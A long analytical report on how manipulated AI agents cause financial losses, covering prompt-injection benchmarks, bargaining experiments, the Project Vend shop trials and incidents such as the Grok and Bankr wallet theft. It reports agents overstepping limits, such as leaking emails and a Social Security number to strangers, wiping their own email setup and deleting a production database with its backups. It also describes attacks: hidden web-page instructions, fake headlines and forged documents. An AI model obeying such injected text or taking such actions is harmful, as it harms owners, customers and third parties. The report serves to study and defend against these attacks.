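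Several of the successful attacks contained nothing that looked like an injected command. One researcher, a stranger to the agent's owner, complained about a lost message, blamed the agent and said that time was short. The agent then handed over a list of 124 email records and, when asked, the full text of nine emails unrelated to the complaint. Another agent refused a direct request for a Social Security number, but when asked to forward the whole email, it sent the number, bank details and medical details unredacted. Whether the agents disclosed data depended on how the request was worded, much as it did in the simulated bank.

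The researchers also got two agents to keep answering each other for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens, the units of text that labs charge for. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, so 60,000 tokens would cost at most $2.40 even on one of the most expensive models. An attacker would have to run thousands of such loops to cost a company as much as one stolen invoice payment.

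Damage to other systems could cost more. Ten emails, each with attachments of about 10 megabytes, disabled one owner's mail server. In another case, a stranger pressed an agent to delete a confidential message, but the agent had no tool for deleting it. With the stranger's approval, the agent wiped its own email setup instead, and its owner had to reinstall it by hand. The message was still in the online mailbox. In a business, this kind of damage would waste staff time and cause missed orders, and accountants might never connect those losses to an attack.

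### Defences against attackers who adapt

Many published defences have done very well against a fixed list of known attacks, but this is weak evidence of how they would do against a thief who can see that one approach has failed and try another. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* cites 2025 work by Nasr and colleagues in which such adaptive attacks easily got past defences with reported attack success rates of 0%.

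Alizadeh and colleagues list SecAlign, a method that trains a model on pairs of safe and unsafe responses, among the defences whose developers reported near-zero injection success in their tests. Meta entered SecAlign-70B, a model trained this way, in Gray Swan's second competition, and participants broke it too. Successful attacks on it came faster after several thousand attempts, probably because participants reused an approach that one of them had found. The SecPO experiments showed that training can still help a great deal against persistent attackers.

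*Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) tests attack and defence together by having one AI system attack another over as many as ten rounds. The researchers ran 50 contests in each of 21 scenarios, using basic versions of the attacker and defender on a small open model. The attacker won more than 70% of the contests in seven scenarios and fewer than 20% in nine, including three in which it never won. The model was the same throughout, so the difference came from the task and its setting, and a company can't judge how safe its own agent is from a model's average score.

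### How far robustness has improved

System cards, the safety reports that labs publish with new models, now regularly cover prompt injection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on it, as does the Claude Fable 5.2 card, which Mowshowitz reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). But labs have measured it differently. When VentureBeat compared developers' disclosures around the time of GPT-5.2, only one developer had published how the attack success rate rises between the first attempt and the 200th.

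The best evidence of progress therefore comes from running the same test on successive models. According to Digital Applied (2026), an agency that reviewed the card for Claude Fable 5, adaptive attacks on the model as a coding agent succeeded 0.41% of the time, about a fifth of the 2.09% rate for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer restrictions, had the best result so far on Gray Swan's injection benchmark. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the next card, notes a further improvement against indirect injection.

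Google's models have improved as well. When Gray Swan replayed 2,679 successful attacks from its second competition, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison slightly favors the newer model because nobody had designed those attacks for it. In the agent-swarm experiments, where attackers did adapt, about a third of attacks on Gemini 4 Argon still succeeded at the largest budget.

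OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol a robustness score of 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). If these scores are the shares of attacks that failed, about one in 10,000 direct attacks succeeded, compared with about one in 35 indirect attacks. Indirect injection was also the larger problem in Gray Swan's 2025 competition, and it matters more for an agent that reads other people's email.

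People do not set an especially high standard for resisting manipulation. In Latent Space's *Red-Teaming after Mythos*, a June 2026 interview, Gray Swan co-founder Matt Fredrikson describes a contest in which attackers could either deceive gig workers doing tasks in a web browser or use prompt injection against an agent doing the same tasks. Skilled attackers fooled the people 60–70% of the time, but succeeded against a couple of the agents only a handful of times. Fredrikson was surprised by how well those agents did, but does not conclude that they are safer than people. Some leading models still fall for messages that no person would believe, such as an email announcing that everything is a simulation and asking for all future mail. His co-founder, Zico Kolter, adds that models have become more robust because labs train them for it, and that making models bigger does not have the same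 effect. Both men sell testing and guardrails, so they have a reason to stress the remaining danger but no reason to invent the good results.

### Why low rates can still mean near-certain success

Even a rate below 1% can be a poor defence against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt has the same chance p of working, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

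1 − (1 − p)^n

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 3% | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 8.5% | 59% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At Claude Opus 4.5's 0.5% rate, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 140 attempts. For Fable 5, the risk depends on what the 0.41% rate measures. If it is the success rate of a single attempt, an attacker who used all 200 attempts that Anthropic allowed per scenario would have a 56% chance of breaking through. If it is the share of scenarios broken after all 200 attempts, the agent is far safer.

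Real attempts are not independent, and some targets are much harder than others. Participants attacked Claude Opus 4.5 about 12,000 times across 37 forbidden behaviours, an average of some 320 attempts each. If every attempt had a 0.5% chance of success and attempts were spread evenly, they should have triggered about 30 of the 37 behaviours, but they triggered 13. A company's agent may therefore resist far longer than the table indicates, or fail much sooner if its task is one of the weak ones. Across the whole competition, successes against each model kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign of attackers running out of ideas.

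Repeated attempts are risky if the target can see them. A shop can block a customer after the fifth strange message, and the importer might become suspicious of 140 unusual invoices. But an attacker with access to the same model can test attacks privately and send only the one that worked. In Gray Swan's replays, successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. The 44 replayed attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on every other model in the competition, at rates between 44% and 81%. This supports the concern that one injection could work against many companies.

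### From success rates to dollars

The experiments involved no real victims and little or no real money, so these rates don't measure financial losses. Gray Swan's first competition counted a leaked medical record and a passage of copyrighted text as one success each. The second counted a missed deadline and a hidden flaw in a company's software equally, though their costs could differ by a factor of thousands.

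An agent that attackers fool less often can still lose a company more money per attempted attack. Suppose 5% of attacks on a refund agent succeed, at a cost of $400 per success, while 0.5% of attacks on an invoice agent succeed, at a cost of $20,000 per success. The average attempt then costs the company $20 for the refund agent and $100 for the invoice agent.

Success rates can also fail to reflect the most useful precautions. If the company limits the refund agent to $50 per payout, attacks may still succeed 5% of the time. The agent's benchmark score then stays the same, even though the company's average loss per attempt falls from $20 to $2.50.

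## Experiments on overpaying, bad bargains and unearned refunds

Lies and stubborn haggling can cost a company money even when its agent reads no hidden instruction, and some agents make concessions just because a counterparty asks. The hotel's agent that cut its rate to match an invented rival offer was following a sensible policy, since matching a real offer might have won the booking, but it had no way to check the customer's story.

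### Fake reviews in a simulated market

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which AI agents do both the buying and the selling. A customer's agent receives a request, such as a particular Mexican dish at a restaurant with live music. It searches for suitable restaurants, exchanges messages with their agents and pays one of the restaurants. A second version replaces restaurants with building contractors.

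To test manipulation, the researchers put misleading text in a business's description of itself. Some resembled dishonest advertising, with fake awards, invented reviews or alarming claims about competitors. The rest was prompt injection, in a mild form and a stronger form with an emergency announcement. The researchers measured the average number of payments, out of a possible three, that went to the manipulative business.

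Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly reacted to any of these tactics, and GPT-4.1 also resisted them well. Gemini 2.5 Flash did too, except against the stronger injection in the restaurant market, where its payments to honest restaurants appear to have fallen to 1.6 out of 3. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B did much worse. Injection often diverted all their payments to the manipulator, and fake awards and reviews were enough to win extra payments from GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B.

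A diverted payment, like the purchase of the wrong basketball shoes, does not necessarily cause a loss equal to the amount paid. The manipulation test counted payments, so its results do not include an average loss in dollars.

The agents had another weakness, which a seller could exploit without lying. They accepted the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time, which typically gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage over the slowest. Even Claude Sonnet 4.5, the hardest model to manipulate, always took the first proposal under some conditions. A seller could benefit by replying instantly with a high price. It is less certain that the agents would have accepted a much worse offer, because a related test of search order used three identical businesses. If the proposals were also identical, the customer lost nothing by taking the first one.

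### Strange arguments about coffee beans

*Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, a May 2026 follow-up by Huang, Payne and colleagues, reduced the market to one buyer and one seller. The seller has ten coffee beans and values each at $4. The buyer has $30 and values each bean at $8. Any price between $4 and $8 per bean leaves both better off. The researchers counted a sale below $4 per bean as a loss for the seller, who would have done better not to sell.

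The researchers used a language model to produce about 30,000 bargaining strategies from 2,500 Wikipedia articles, on subjects ranging from game theory to climate science. Most of the arguments that buyers made using these strategies would probably seem ridiculous to a person. Some buyers cited treaties that don't exist, and others announced emergencies or claimed that a technical limit prevented them from paying more.

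When GPT-5 played both sides without special strategies, it never sold at a loss in 1,000 negotiations. Against buyers using the strange arguments, it did so 0.5% of the time, compared with 0.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 17.1% for Qwen3-4B. "Break" is therefore a strong word for the effect on GPT-5. The models coped well with familiar pressure, such as an extreme opening offer or an appeal to authority. Huang and colleagues suspect that training had covered those tactics but not the stranger ones, which is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

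The losses per deal are also small. A seller who sells all ten beans at $3 each loses $10, so if this happens in 0.5% of negotiations, the average loss is 5 cents per negotiation. At Qwen3-4B's rate, the average would be $1.71, and in its worst deals that model lost nearly all of the $40 its stock was worth.

Counting only sales below $4 as losses leaves out profitable sales at poor prices. At $6 a bean, the buyer can afford five and the seller gains $10. At $4.10, the buyer can afford seven and the seller gains 70 cents. The seller gives up $9.30 in possible profit, nearly as much as it would lose by selling everything at $3, but this isn't counted as a loss. Ordinary software that blocked any sale below $4 would have prevented every seller loss counted in the experiment, but it would have allowed the sale at $4.10.

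### Buyers who pay almost their maximum

Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (2026) measures how good a deal the tested model gets as a buyer. The buyer has a secret maximum price, and the seller has a lower secret minimum. The buyer scores 1 if it pays the seller's minimum and 0 if it pays its own maximum. GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each bargained for up to ten rounds with a seller running on Gemini 3 Flash.

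The buyers almost always reached a deal, but all four models scored at or near zero. If a company were willing to pay $100 for a part that its supplier would sell for $60, an agent with that score would pay close to $100. Explicitly telling the models to get the best outcome for the user helped GPT-5.4 most, raising its score by 0.12, which would save the company $4.80 on the part. GPT-4.1 made little effort in 95% of tasks, while the other three models bargained diligently in roughly 90% and still got poor prices.

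When the buyers agreed to negotiate, sellers that tried to manipulate them did no better than ordinary sellers, because the ordinary sellers were already getting nearly everything. A company reviewing its purchases would therefore struggle to tell an attack from normal business.

Gemini 3 Flash did very well as a seller but badly as a buyer. This suggests that its poor results as a buyer came partly from the buyer's position, perhaps because the seller always named the first price, and not just from a general inability to bargain. A company that sells through an agent might even profit when other companies' buying agents bargain badly.

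### Customers who want more than they are owed

*Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, 2025) tests how AI customer-service agents respond to people seeking benefits they don't deserve, such as refunds or free rebookings. Its 100 scripted messages cover ten kinds of business. All are direct prompt injections, using techniques such as role play, disguised wording and splitting a forbidden request into parts that look harmless.

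Each model gave one reply to each message. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 then scored each reply from 0 to 5 on how far it gave the customer what they wanted, and a score of 4 or 5 counted as a successful attack. About 56% of attacks on airline support succeeded, compared with 28% for the hotel front desk and between 13% and 17% for the bank, the car dealer and the shopping hotline. In housing, healthcare and second-hand sales, the rate was between 2% and 6%.

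| Model | Success rate, adjusted for type of business and judge |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 26.5% |
| GPT-5 | 22.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.0% |
| GPT-4o | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 6.5% |

GPT-5 did worse than the older GPT-4o, so a company could not assume that upgrading its model would make it safer. The ranking of businesses is less reliable, because if Zhang divided the scripts evenly, each business faced only about ten of them, and a few unusually good messages could explain much of the airline's result. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also judged their own replies as well as the other models'.

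The agents had no tools and could not issue refunds, so the customers won only verbal concessions. In the best-known concession of this kind, a car dealer's chatbot agreed to sell a car for a dollar. What a similar reply would cost a real airline depends on the software behind the agent. If the agent could issue $200 vouchers freely, a 56% success rate would cost the airline an average of $112 per attempt. If the voucher system first checked whether the airline had cancelled the customer's flight, a customer with a false claim would get no voucher, even if the agent agreed to one.

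### A real shop with a small budget

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, let an agent run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. According to Anthropic, the agent, which was called Claudius and ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, had to stock the shop, set prices and avoid bankruptcy. It lost money over time. Mischievous employees got it to sell products, especially tungsten cubes, at what Anthropic calls a substantial loss.

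That November, Wall Street Journal journalists tried a newer version in their newsroom. Within days it had given away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 it had agreed to buy for "marketing purposes", according to the Journal's account, republished by To Vima. One journalist invented a company rule and told the agent to stop charging, and it cut every price to zero, according to a passage quoted by FlowingData.

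The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish* reports that the AI-run shop lost more than $1,000 in three weeks. The trial also added an AI supervisor, but staff forged a board resolution that both agents accepted. A second agent adds little protection if it accepts the same forged document as the first.

The shop at Anthropic improved its results. *Project Vend*, a summary of the company's second report, lists an upgrade to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, better tools for tracking customers and stock, web search, and an AI chief executive. The shop also expanded to three locations. According to The Decoder, it now makes a profit, and weeks with negative margins are largely over. Anthropic changed the model and the tools together, so it is hard to tell which helped more.

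The newsroom's results were probably worse in large part because its customers were trying to see what they could get away with. A loss of $1,000 would hardly matter to most companies, but it was small mainly because the shop was small. The agent gave away almost everything it had, and it could have lost more with more stock or a larger bank balance.

### What contracts and fraud teams would change

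The journalists had little to fear from forging a document because they were taking part in an experiment. A real customer who did the same might lose their account or face prosecution, and a supplier who cheated a purchasing agent might lose the next order. Microsoft Research's simulation treats every negotiation as separate, with no reputation or future business at stake. Many people who could exploit an agent in a simulation would probably not try it on a company they deal with regularly.

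Most real customers are also honest, but every buyer in the coffee-bean experiment uses a manipulative strategy. If only one customer in 200 did so, the average cost per negotiation would fall from 5 cents to 0.025 cents.

Companies can also sometimes reverse a bad deal. A hotel whose booking terms let it correct an obvious pricing error could cancel the cheap rooms before the guests arrived, although this would take staff time and might lose customers. A retailer's fraud team might notice 50 refund claims from the same address. The simulated businesses have neither cancellation terms nor a fraud team.

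Other simplifications make the experiments understate the risk to real businesses. Zhang's customers get one reply and can't rephrase the request or open a new chat, as real customers can. In Bansal and colleagues' market, nobody learns from earlier sales, but real customers can remember a trick that worked and tell others.

### False news and forced trades

Trading agents face a different problem because they are built to act quickly on new information. *Fake News, Real Crashes*, from October 2026, tests an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model. The agent reads market data and news, then decides whether to buy, sell or hold one of 15 US stocks. Fabricated news changed its decision 62% of the time, compared with 14% for injected instructions.

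This difference makes sense because a command to ignore the trading policy conflicts with the agent's task, while a false report about a company looks like the evidence the policy tells it to use. The agent relied heavily on superficial signs of credibility and could not check whether the report was true. GPT-5, a stronger model, still changed its decision in 45% of tests with five of the most effective attacks.

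The false items changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's decision 46% of the time when they looked like ordinary headlines, but the model seemed immune when the researchers labelled the same items as adversarial. A company that tested only with labelled items would have greatly underestimated its risk.

To estimate the financial effect, the researchers replayed two months of real prices for six stocks. The agent had $10,000 and could borrow another $10,000. A single false report triggered roughly $16,000 of orders, but they barely changed the value of the agent's account.

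| Average change in the account's final value | One false report | Repeated false reports |
|---|---|---|
| Good news, which makes the agent buy | +$30 | +$1,309 |
| Bad news, which makes it sell or stay out | +$125 | −$309 |

In three of the four cases, the victim ended up with more money than it would have had without the attack. This was luck, because the attacker controlled the trades but whether they made money depended on the market. One stock gained $4,904 during the campaign of repeated good news. Excluding that stock, the average gain would have been about $590 instead of $1,309. The same campaign increased the account's largest fall from its peak by an average of 7.9 percentage points.

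The $16,000 is therefore the size of a bet that the agent would not otherwise have made. If the stock then rose or fell 3%, the account would gain or lose $480. The more predictable cost is slippage, the difference between the expected price and the actual one. The researchers estimate it at $5 to $20 for a thinly traded stock and less for the large companies in their test. Counting the full value of forced trades as a loss would overstate this cost at least 800-fold.

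### One trick on many copies

As with injections, a customer who finds a bargaining trick that fools one agent can try it on others built on the same model. The importance of the 0.5% loss rate in the coffee-bean experiment therefore depends on whether some arguments work reliably. If every strange argument has the same small chance of working each time, a buyer would gain an average of 5 cents per attempt, which might not cover the cost of computing. But if one argument in 200 almost always works and the rest almost never do, a buyer who paid 5 cents per attempt would spend about $10 to find a good one. The buyer could then take $10 from every seller using the same agent, recovering the cost of the search from the first.

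The truth may lie between these cases, but some tricks work very consistently. Two of the false reports in *Fake News, Real Crashes* changed the trading agent's decision for all 15 stocks in all ten repetitions. They were less reliable against GPT-5, so a trick that works on every copy of one agent may fail on a different model.

Small losses spread over many companies are also easy to ignore. Suppose 1,000 shops use the same agent, and each shop has 300 customers a year who trick the agent out of $10 apiece. Each shop loses $3,000 a year, which may not justify an investigation, but together the shops lose $3 million. The agent's supplier is best placed to see the pattern.

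In financial markets, losses can grow faster than the number of agents, because each sale lowers the price for the next seller. Suppose 100 agents each hold $16,000 of a stock, and each sale lowers the price by 0.01%. If all of them sell, they receive about 0.5% less on average and lose about $8,000 together. With 200 agents, the average reduction is about 1% and the total loss is about $32,000, four times as much.

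Wang and Saxena (2026) simulated a much more severe case in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*. They first showed that GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash each sold an entire holding after reading one fake headline. The models did the same after reading the hoax press release that cut Emulex's market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000. When 400 agents that traded this way read the fake headline, the simulated market crashed in every run.

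The trading pause that US exchanges use for large stocks did not start in any of the 300 runs with the headline. Automatic halts and strict loss limits prevented the crash when they worked outside the model and did not wait for it to respond. The number 400 depends on how much other trading the simulation includes, so it does not give a threshold for a real exchange. Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts with trading agents by September 2026, but their owners use different models and hold different stocks.

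## Recorded thefts and attempted attacks on deployed agents

A real-world incident counts as a loss from a manipulated agent only if an outsider changed what the agent did and somebody lost money, goods or data without agreeing to the risk. Only one of the four cryptocurrency cases that writers often list together as thefts from AI agents clearly meets both conditions.

### The theft through Grok and Bankr

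Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies in public when people mention it on the social network X. Bankr is a separate service whose bot makes cryptocurrency transactions on request. For example, a user can post a request for $10 of a token, and the bot buys it. Every X account that interacts with Bankr automatically gets a wallet, which works roughly like a bank account. Grok's account had one, and Bankr's bot treated Grok's posts as orders from the wallet's owner.

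Bankr's bot could move money and relied on X to identify who was giving the order. Grok had no tool for moving money, but it could write posts, so a stranger who got it to post the right sentence could spend what was in Grok's wallet.

According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, the fullest account, an attacker sent Grok a message containing a payment order in Morse code in early May 2026. Grok translated it into plain English in a public reply that also tagged Bankr's bot. The bot treated the reply as an order and sent 3 billion units of a token called DRB to the attacker, who never needed the wallet's private keys. The attacker had deleted the original message by the time CryptoSlate looked for it, so the details of its wording come from other people's posts.

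The wallet also needed permission to make large transfers, which it got from a Bankr membership token. CryptoSlate reports that the attacker found this token already in the wallet. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* and Rivera Campos's *How Grok got prompt-injected* (2026) report that the attacker sent it as a gift. If the attacker did send it, Bankr's design let a stranger add permissions to someone else's account without the owner doing anything.

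Grok did more or less what a translation tool should do, and its reply might have passed a test of Grok alone. The harm came from Bankr treating a chatbot's output as an order. CryptoSlate argues that ordinary software should protect the point where a system authorises a transaction, by limiting amounts and checking recipients against an approved list. Bankr's documentation already described some such controls. A limit of $1,000 per transfer would have cut the loss from this order by more than 99%, although the attacker could have repeated the order until somebody noticed.

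Grok had already lost money this way. In March 2025 Bankr's founder, who uses the name 0xDeployer, wrote that somebody had tricked Grok into sending away fees it had earned. The part of the post quoted by BlockTempo (2025) gives no amount. BlockTempo reports that he then cut the connection between Bankr and Grok. ForkLog's *Bankr Developers Disable Token Creation for Grok* links the decision to a rush of new tokens with names suggested by Grok, and quotes him as saying that Grok was not built to look after a wallet.

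Bankr added the block within days of the first theft but left it out when it later rewrote its agent. After the May 2026 theft, it added a stricter block and pointed users to optional controls, including a setting that stops the bot from acting on replies on X.

### Whose money it was

The wallet's money came from fees on trades of a token that Grok had named. In March 2025 an X user asked Grok for a token name, Grok suggested DebtReliefBot, or DRB, and Bankr launched the token. According to BlockTempo, the launch system charged a 1% fee on each trade and gave 40% of the fee to the token's creator, so a $1,000 trade earned the creator $4. Grok's wallet received these payments and similar ones from other tokens. Its income passed $180,000 within days, and ForkLog later put it above $500,000.

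This makes it hard to say who lost the money. Bankr says that whoever controls Grok's X account controls the wallet, which would point to xAI. But Bankr also said that nobody at xAI administered the wallet and that Bankr itself held no keys to it. The founder proposed discussing the unreturned tokens with the DRB community, as if its members had a claim to them. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* lists DRB holders among those allegedly harmed. Their own DRB tokens could lose value when the thief sold, and Rivera Campos reports that the price swung briefly. None of these accounts estimates the holders' losses.

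Bankr dropped the safeguard, but the stolen tokens did not belong to Bankr. The company probably paid for staff time and may have lost some customers, but others bore most of the cost. That may have made Bankr less careful, though a single case can't establish that it caused the lapse, since engineers also forget things during rewrites at companies that pay for all of their own mistakes.

### How much the thief took and returned

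Estimates of the tokens' value range from $150,000 to $200,000. BeInCrypto puts it at about $174,000 at the time of the transfer, CryptoSlate at $155,000 to $200,000, and the AI Incident Database at about $200,000. The differences probably come from the price each source used. At $174,000, each of the 3 billion DRB tokens was worth about six thousandths of a cent, so a small change in price adds up. The thief may have received less than any of these amounts, because selling so many tokens at once tends to push the price down.

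The number of reports makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* is labelled as AI-written. The AI Incident Database's entry draws on two articles, one of which is Rivera Campos's post for Giskard, a company that sells tests for this kind of attack. Anyone can confirm the transfer itself on the public ledger.

Bankr's founder said 80% of the funds came back. If so, the remaining loss was between $30,000 and $40,000, which the parties were still discussing when CryptoSlate and BeInCrypto published their reports. Some reports described the unreturned money as an informal "bug bounty", a reward companies pay people for reporting security flaws. The DRB Task Force, a group of token holders, rejected this description and called the case theft. The group said the attacker offered to return the money only after community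 members had identified him.

A company should not budget for an 80% recovery based on this case. If victims could identify one thief in four, and each identified thief returned 80% while the others returned nothing, the average recovery would be 20%. A theft of $174,000 would then cost about $139,000 on average.

### Freysa, AIXBT and Lobstar Wilde

Freysa was a game in which players were supposed to manipulate an AI agent. In November 2024 its operators gave the agent control of a prize fund, told it never to release the money, and charged players to try to persuade it to. The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) reports that 195 players sent 482 messages before one of them misled the agent about what its payment function did and won $47,316.

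The first message cost $10, each later one cost 0.78% more than the one before, and 70% of the fees went into the prize. At those prices, 482 messages would have cost about $53,000, so the players together probably paid more than the winner received. Willison (2024), in *0xfreysa/agent*, calls the game in effect a prompt injection challenge with a financial incentive, and notes that anyone could inspect the system's instructions and source code. The winner manipulated the agent but did not steal the money, because the operators had offered it as a prize. The newsroom shop that gave away its stock is a similar case, because the journalists were there to test it.

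AIXBT, a bot that comments on cryptocurrency markets, lost 55 units of the currency ether, worth about $100,000, in March 2025. According to The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025), the bot's maintainer said that somebody had gained access to the dashboard operators use to control the bot, and that the loss was "not a result of agent manipulation". The article suggests that the attacker may have manipulated the bot through posts on social media, and notes that no detailed technical account had appeared.

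The maintainer was better placed to know, and the team paused the dashboard, changed servers and moved its keys, as one would after a break-in. But he also had a reason to protect the bot's reputation, since people were trading a token tied to it, and the token's price fell more than 21% that day. On balance, this was probably an ordinary break-in, in which the intruder issued commands through the operator's control panel and didn't need to deceive the agent.

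The agent Lobstar Wilde lost the largest amount on paper, mostly through its own mistake. In February 2026 Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave it $50,000 in cryptocurrency and the goal of turning that into $1 million. Strangers then created a token named after the agent and gave it 5% of the supply. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, an X user asked it for money to treat an uncle who had supposedly caught tetanus from a lobster. The agent, which often sent small gifts, tried to send about $300 worth of tokens but instead sent its entire holding, worth about $441,000 at the market price.

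Pash traced the error to a software crash that had wiped the agent's recent memory. After restarting, the agent had no record that it already owned about 52 million tokens, so when it bought a small amount for the gift, it treated its full balance as the new purchase. If the story about the uncle was a lie, it accounted for only the intended gift of about $300. The crash caused the rest of the loss, and an honest request could have had the same result.

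The recipient sold the tokens within about 15 minutes for around $40,000, or 9% of their $441,000 value on paper. Counting the full $441,000 as the agent's loss assumes that it could have sold all the tokens without lowering the price, which the recipient could not do. The agent also hadn't paid for most of them. Publicity about the mistake brought in more trading fees, and the agent's wallet reportedly held more than $300,000 by the end of that weekend.

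| Case | Headline amount | Apparent cause | Loss from a manipulated agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freysa, November 2024 | $47,316 | Persuasion in a paid game | No, the operators offered the money as a prize |
| AIXBT, March 2025 | About $100,000 | Break-in through a control panel | Probably not |
| Lobstar Wilde, February 2026 | About $441,000 | Memory lost in a crash | No, except perhaps the intended gift of about $300 |
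| Grok and Bankr, May 2026 | $150,000–$200,000 | An injected order that one AI system passed to another | Yes, with about 80% reportedly returned |

The headline amounts total roughly $760,000, and less than a quarter of that comes from the Grok and Bankr theft. The March 2025 trick that cost Grok its fees also belongs in the count, but it isn't in the total because there is no amount for it.

### Incidents outside cryptocurrency

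Two incidents from 2026 involved ordinary companies and caused real harm, but apparently neither had an attacker. Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, describes how an agent exposed the bank balances and spending of a chief executive, Shane Mac, to colleagues in his company's workplace chat. The leak happened because several agents shared one cloud computer, and it caused no direct loss.

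Giskard, which published Rivera Campos's account of the Grok theft, also describes an accident in April 2026, when a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted a startup's production database and every backup in nine seconds. Giskard blames credentials that gave the agent far more access than it needed.

Neither incident belongs in a total of losses from manipulated agents, but both matter when deciding how much to spend on security. Tighter permissions would have reduced the damage from the deletion and would also limit what an attacker could do with the same agent, so a company that counts only attacks will undervalue them. A company may also tighten permissions after an accident, even if it has never lost money to an outsider.

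A widely repeated story about a procurement agent that approved $5 million in false orders appears to have no primary source, such as a statement from the victim, a court filing or an investigator's report. If the story is true, the loss would be at least 25 times the Grok theft, so including it would change any estimate of total losses. It should be left out until somebody produces evidence.

The $5 million figure would need checking even if the story were true. A company that approves an order but discovers the fraud before paying could cancel it. The $5 million would then be the amount the attacker tried to take, and the direct loss might be much smaller or zero.

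### Traps on web pages and in invoices

Security companies also look for attacks before anyone reports a loss. Google scanned public web pages and found that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Three months is too short a period to support a forecast, and one attacker copying the same text to many pages could also produce an increase.

A scan like Google's can find text meant to manipulate agents, but it can't show whether any agent read the text and obeyed it. It also can't cover injections in private emails or in invoices like the ones the furniture importer's agent reads. The 32% figure therefore measures attempts on one part of the internet and can't be converted into dollar losses.

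The security company Zscaler found two campaigns whose purpose was easier to identify. The attackers pushed their sites up the search results so that agents would find them, and hid instructions in parts of the pages that people don't see (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*). One site posed as software documentation. It told coding agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, and directed the payment to the attackers' cryptocurrency wallet.

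Zscaler then sent its own agent to the site, running it on 26 models in a controlled environment. The agent made the payment on four of them (15%), including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini. The share of agents in use that would pay could be higher or lower, because some models have far more users than others.

The attackers may have kept the price low on purpose. If 10,000 agents read the page and 15% paid, the attackers would collect $4,500, while each victim would lose only $3. A spending limit of $50 per payment would not stop the charge. Requiring approval for every new payee would, but it would also interrupt the agent's work more often.

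The other campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told agents to treat the fake site as authoritative. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated it as legitimate when they had nothing to compare it with. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had resisted almost all manipulation in Microsoft's simulated market, so doing well against one kind of deception does not guarantee safety from another. No model was fooled once Zscaler supplied the genuine site for comparison. Supplying the genuine site is a simple precaution for well-known services but won't help with an unfamiliar supplier.

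Zscaler showed that attackers had set these traps and that some models fell for them in a test, but not that a real company's agent had paid. Even a $3 payment in the attackers' wallet would not prove that, because the first site also tried to cheat human developers, and one of them could have sent the money.

In October 2026 Sublime Security, an email security company, described a fraud that used invoices for about $88,000. An attacker would need more than 29,000 of the $3 payments to match one such invoice. The $88,000 is the amount the fraudsters requested, and showing a loss would require evidence that it was paid. Attributing that loss to a manipulated agent would also require evidence that the agent approved the invoice, since false invoices have long deceived human employees.

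### Why the public record is incomplete

Cryptocurrency cases are prominent partly because their evidence is public. Anyone can look up a transfer on a public ledger and see the amount, the time, and the sending and receiving addresses. Observers could follow the sale of Lobstar Wilde's tokens as it happened, and Bankr's bot announced its payment to the thief on X. If the furniture importer's agent paid a false invoice, the evidence would be in the importer's accounts and its bank's records. The company could repay anyone affected, settle privately, and never mention the agent. Its insurer might learn of the loss through a claim, but the public probably wouldn't.

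The cryptocurrency agents were also unusually exposed, because strangers could talk to them in public and the agents or the systems connected to them could send money immediately. CryptoSlate notes that recovering such a transfer depends on the other party, public pressure or the police, whereas a bank can sometimes stop an ordinary payment. Most companies would not let an agent that handles invoices take questions from the public on X, so a typical business agent may be harder to steal from than these cases suggest. Total losses may still be higher than these cases suggest, because companies use agents for much more than cryptocurrency and can keep their losses private.

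Estimating the total number of thefts from known cases would require knowing what share becomes public. Five known thefts would imply about 100 in all if one in 20 became public, or about 1,000 if one in 200 did. There is no good basis for choosing between these totals, and no reliable count of deployed agents to use in converting either one into a yearly risk for one company.

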